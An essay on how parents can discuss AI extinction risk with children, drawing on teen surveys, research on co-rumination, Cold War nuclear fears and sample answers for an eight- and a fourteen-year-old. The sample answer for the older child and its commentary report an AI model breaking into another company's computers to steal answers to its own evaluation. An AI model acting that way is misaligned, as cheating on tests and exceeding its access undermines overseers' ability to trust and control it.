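Teenagers rarely mention extinction when a survey asks them what could go wrong. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. Of these teenagers, 26% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a positive one. They were more hopeful about their own lives, with only 15% expecting a negative effect.

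Detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, put a rough upper limit of 3% on the share of these teenagers who expected AI to kill them within 20 years. That is the share who called AI's effect on them "very negative", the answer anyone expecting to be killed would presumably have chosen. But teenagers who thought extinction was possible but unlikely could have chosen any answer.

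The researchers asked the 354 teenagers who expected harm to society to explain their main reason in their own words. About a third mentioned relying too much on AI or losing the ability to think or create, and a quarter mentioned jobs. Only 7% called AI a threat, or about 2% of all the teenagers surveyed. Another 6% expected people to misuse it. One girl wrote that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans".

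Many more teenagers say they are worried when a survey question mentions the danger. In a 2024 YouGov poll reported by TIME, 47% of American teenagers were concerned that advanced AI could escape human control. In the same poll, 80% thought it important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI and 77% said the same of climate change (Fortune, 2024), but that gap is too small to show that they cared more about AI.

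Surveys about other fears show the same difference. *AI Anxiety Among Teens as 36% Worry It Will Take Their Jobs*, from Compare the Cloud, reports a BBC survey of 4,500 13- to 16-year-olds, and Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026) covers European teenagers. The middle column of this table combines their results with those of the YouGov poll, so its rows can't be ranked against each other.

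| Fear | Worried when a survey named it | Gave it as their reason for expecting harm (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| Depending on AI too much | 54% | 34% |
| Losing jobs or careers | 36% | 25% |
| Misinformation | 59% | 13% |
| AI as a threat, or out of human control | 47% | 7% |

Companionship with chatbots seems to worry parents more than their children. In the Pew survey, 58% of parents were not okay with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, and 12% of teenagers had done so. But among the teenagers who expected AI to harm society, only 2% gave damage to relationships as their reason and 1% gave mental health, while 5% gave harm to schooling.

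General questions about anxiety are harder to interpret. Gizmodo reports that about four in ten members of Generation Z told Gallup they were anxious about AI. The share was 60% among those who didn't use it and 28% among those who used it daily. They may have been thinking of jobs, war or their own mental health. According to California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds*, Gallup interviewed people aged 14 to 29, so many of them were adults.

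All of these figures come from teenagers and young adults, so they don't show what an eight-year-old fears. The two surveys that come closest to asking about extinction also took place at least eleven months before the warnings of September 2026.

### Twelve-year-olds and "what if"

Around age 12, children become much better at reasoning about things that haven't happened. The psychologist who writes the ParentMap column says that younger children worry too, but a 12-year-old can think about the fate of the planet and go from one "what if" to the next. Bright, sensitive children who lie awake asking about death may find it especially hard to stop these thoughts.

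The argument that people could lose control of AI depends on systems becoming more capable than people, having the wrong goals, and being impossible to stop. A 14-year-old can follow this and notice that any of these steps might not happen, but an eight-year-old will probably remember only how it ends. In *Let’s have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, Bernard and McNall (2026) make a similar point about 10-year-olds, who they think can't yet tell a disagreement within the AI industry from news that the world is ending.

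Older children can understand the danger better, but they can also dwell on it more, and a parent can make this worse by joining in. Psychologists call this *co-rumination*, when two people go over a problem again and again, concentrating on the details and on how bad it feels. The columnist remembers a boy of 12 who came home upset by a lesson on ocean warming. He and his mother talked for an hour, looked things up and became sad together. The mother thought it was one of the best conversations they had ever had, but the three months that followed were their worst.

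Research on mothers and adolescents has linked co-rumination to more anxiety and depression in the child, but also to a closer relationship. That doesn't prove that the talks cause the anxiety, since an anxious child gives a parent more to talk about, and both the boy and his mother were already prone to anxiety. Parents find the problem hard to notice because the closeness they feel in these talks is real.

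The columnist advises parents to accept the child's fear while expressing confidence in the child. A parent might agree that the thought is scary and add, "I know you can handle hard thoughts." She also recommends ending the conversation after about 20 minutes and then doing something physical or useful, such as taking a walk or writing to a member of Congress. Parents should watch their own reactions, because children learn from them how to respond to fear.

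The small action doesn't have to match the scale of the problem. Part of its purpose is to help the child stop dwelling on the problem, and a park clean-up can do that without making AI any safer. Suggesting one is honest as long as the parent doesn't claim it will make AI safer.

### Growing up with the bomb

Nuclear war is the closest precedent, because it also threatened everyone at once and children could do nothing to prevent it. According to the column, national surveys from 1975 to 1984 found that a fifth to a third of American high-school seniors expected nuclear or biological destruction to cut their lives short.

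These figures show that many teenagers have lived with such an expectation before, but not whether it harmed them. Surveys of students in their final year of school also miss anyone who has already left. Psychiatrists disagreed about the harm at the time. William Beardslee and John Mack, who questioned American schoolchildren around 1980, thought the nuclear threat was damaging the children's faith in the future. Robert Coles found in his interviews that the children most preoccupied with the bomb tended to have well-off parents who campaigned against it.

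If Coles was right, some children were picking up their parents' fear rather than reacting to the weapons. But interviewing children once can't show what made them anxious. A 2021 survey on climate anxiety by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, which covered people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, has the same limitation. The most distressed tended to believe that governments were failing to act. That belief may have caused the distress, or distressed people may have judged governments more harshly.

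Advice to parents about climate change is much like the advice about AI. The Optimist Daily (2021) quotes the psychologist Susie Burke, who warns parents not to play down a child's feelings and tells them to listen instead. It also recommends involving children in practical action so that they feel less helpless.

Children who have heard only the warnings about AI may not know that experts disagree about whether an AI that could overpower humanity will ever exist, and that many experts don't expect a catastrophe. Parents can honestly offer this as comfort, unlike with nuclear weapons, which already exist, or climate change, which is already happening.

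### What adults say now

When children ask about the danger, Bernard and McNall suggest telling them that some very clever people share their worry, and are slowing down and adding safety checks because of it. The answer is short, it doesn't dismiss the worry, and a young child could understand it.

The answer is also partly wrong. Amodei had called for a joint slowdown, which is different from slowing down, and Coxon's complaint was that the companies were racing, so the answer is too reassuring about them. It also makes scientific opinion sound too alarming by leaving out every expert who isn't worried.

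A child who later discovers that nobody had slowed down might trust the adult less. Bernard and McNall should take this seriously, because they argue that a child who hears "Don't worry about it" learns not to bring that adult the next worry. They may well be right, though they cite no research for it. McNall founded a company that provides character-education programmes to schools, so she has an interest in their call for more teacher training.

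Other advice for parents is mostly about AI products that children already use. In another ParentMap column, a psychologist admits to being "slightly terrified" by the warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then turns to what children are doing with chatbots in their bedrooms. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) suggests discussing how companies design AI products, why they build them that way and how using them makes a child feel. These subjects are sensible and match what teenagers say they worry about, but they don't help a parent whose child has just asked whether AI will kill everyone.

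*Deadly by Default*, the primer for high-school students, explains the argument at length and in plain language, but its title states the most pessimistic conclusion. A 15-year-old who reads it alone will get a much fuller explanation than in any of the parenting columns, which say little about AI. But the primer leaves out sceptics' objections and the kind of reassurance that the columnists know how to give a frightened child.

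Schools could combine the two, but the main outlines for teaching AI leave that to the teacher. AI4K12, an American initiative, organises the subject into five "big ideas", from how computers perceive the world to AI's impact on society. UNESCO's 2024 framework for students covers ethics, techniques, system design and what it calls a human-centred mindset. Neither lists extinction as a main heading, though a teacher could discuss it under ethics or society.

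Adults can also exaggerate the risk by talking about nothing else. *What We Tell Our Kids About AI* (Karnal and Kreiter, 2026) warns that people may focus so much on what could go wrong that they stop noticing what is going right. This warning may apply more to parents than to their children. In Common Sense Media's European survey, 59% of teenagers thought AI would help society in the long term, compared with 40% of parents.

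### How much to tell them

Some parents would keep the subject from young children because it would distress them for no purpose, since they can't vote or judge the argument, and because they should be free to enjoy being children. This argument is strong for a four-year-old who has heard nothing about the subject. Young children who think about death probably fear dying themselves or losing the people they love, so if they heard that everyone might die, they would mainly understand that their parents might die.

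The case for not raising the subject gets weaker once a child has a phone, or classmates with phones. Parents then can't control whether the child hears about human extinction, but they can still choose whether to talk about it with the child themselves.

Another approach is to answer only what a child asks. Bernard and McNall recommend first asking, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?", because the child's fear is often smaller and more specific than the news. A child who asks whether AI will kill people might have seen a film about robots, or might want to know whether the chatbot on the family's tablet is dangerous, and explaining superintelligence would not address either concern.

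Waiting for questions doesn't help children who don't ask. A teenager may say nothing because nobody at home talks about AI, and in the Pew survey 42% of parents had never talked with their teenager even about using chatbots. A parent who plans to wait for questions needs to make them easy to ask, for example by mentioning a news story about AI without pressing the subject.

There is a good case for telling older children the truth without exaggerating or minimizing the risk, but people disagree about how large the risk is. One parent may put it at 50% and another at 0.1%. Both can truthfully tell a child that experts disagree, but either would mislead the child by presenting their own number as what scientists think. The first parent has reason to be careful with the 50% figure even when calling it a personal view, because a child is likely to give it more weight than the opinions of a thousand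 researchers. That parent can honestly say "I worry about it too" without making their guess the main thing the child remembers.

Leaving something out is also easier to correct than saying something false. A child who learned at 8 that some people worry about AI can learn at 14 how much they worry and why. If a parent says AI can't possibly destroy humanity, the child will eventually find out that well-known scientists think it can, and will have to work out why the parent said otherwise. I think this is the best reason to avoid telling even very young children comforting falsehoods, which parents can do without telling them everything.

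### Two sample answers

These answers are only illustrations. Both assume that the adult has already asked what the child has heard. The first is for a child of eight:

> "Some people who make AI worry that one day it could get so clever that nobody could control it, and it could hurt everyone. Other people who study it don't think that will happen. The AI we have now can't do that. Lots of grown-ups are working on making AI safer, and it isn't your job to fix it. Is there a part that's bothering you most?"

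The first two sentences are accurate and equally important. The third is true of losing control, according to the International AI Safety Report, which Axios was still citing on this point in September. But it will need checking as AI improves, and it doesn't cover people who use AI to make weapons. The answer can say that people are "working on making AI safer," but "making sure AI is safe" would be false. Axios reported that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

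The second answer is for a 14-year-old:

> "I can see why that's on your mind. In a big survey in 2023, at least half of the AI researchers said there was a 5% chance or more that AI would one day wipe people out or take away our control for good. Experts' guesses range from close to zero to almost certain, and nobody can prove who's right. Today's AI can't do it, though this summer one broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test. People are arguing about what the rules should be. I don't know how it will turn out, but I know you can handle thinking about it. Let's look up what our representative has said, and then get something to eat."

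This version reports the survey correctly because it keeps the words "or take away our control for good", which newspapers often dropped. It doesn't mention that most of the researchers invited never replied. It includes "nobody can prove who's right" because a teenager who has learned about probability from dice may think the 5% is a measured frequency. The break-in is the attack on Hugging Face described by Bernard and McNall, in which OpenAI's model stole the answers to its own evaluation. This example gives a teenager something concrete to think about, but it doesn't show that AI could kill anyone.

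The answer's ending follows the ParentMap column in offering some confidence, a small action and then food. A parent who thinks the risk is tiny can say "I think it's very unlikely" instead of "I don't know how it will turn out" and keep the part about the experts the same.

Some shorter answers are tempting but inaccurate:

| Tempting answer | What is wrong with it | A more accurate version |
|---|---|---|
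| "That's not going to happen." | Nobody can know this. | "Lots of experts don't expect it to happen." |
| "It's just science fiction." | Leading AI scientists and company heads have signed a public warning about it. | "Films get it wrong, but some scientists do take it seriously." |
| "Scientists say AI will kill us." | In 2023, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. | "Some scientists think it could." |
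| "There's a 5% chance we'll all die." | The 5% was the middle answer to a question that included outcomes people would survive, and it had no deadline. | "Researchers' guesses are all over the place, and many are around 5%." |

### Evidence from other fears

None of these writers cites a study that tested different ways of telling children about extinction from AI. The experiments on how warnings about AI change people's minds studied adults. The advice to parents therefore rests on research about other fears and on the experience of people who work with children.

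The strongest evidence for it comes from SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), a treatment that works through the parents of anxious children. Accepting the child's fear while expressing confidence is central to the treatment. According to the ParentMap column, a rigorous clinical trial found SPACE as effective as individual cognitive behavioural therapy for the child. But the trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much one sentence would help. Anxiety treatment also usually assumes that the fear is larger than the danger, and nobody knows how large the danger from AI is.

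Parents can't easily tell from a conversation whether it helped. The mother who talked with her son about the oceans thought it went very well, and only learned otherwise over the following months.
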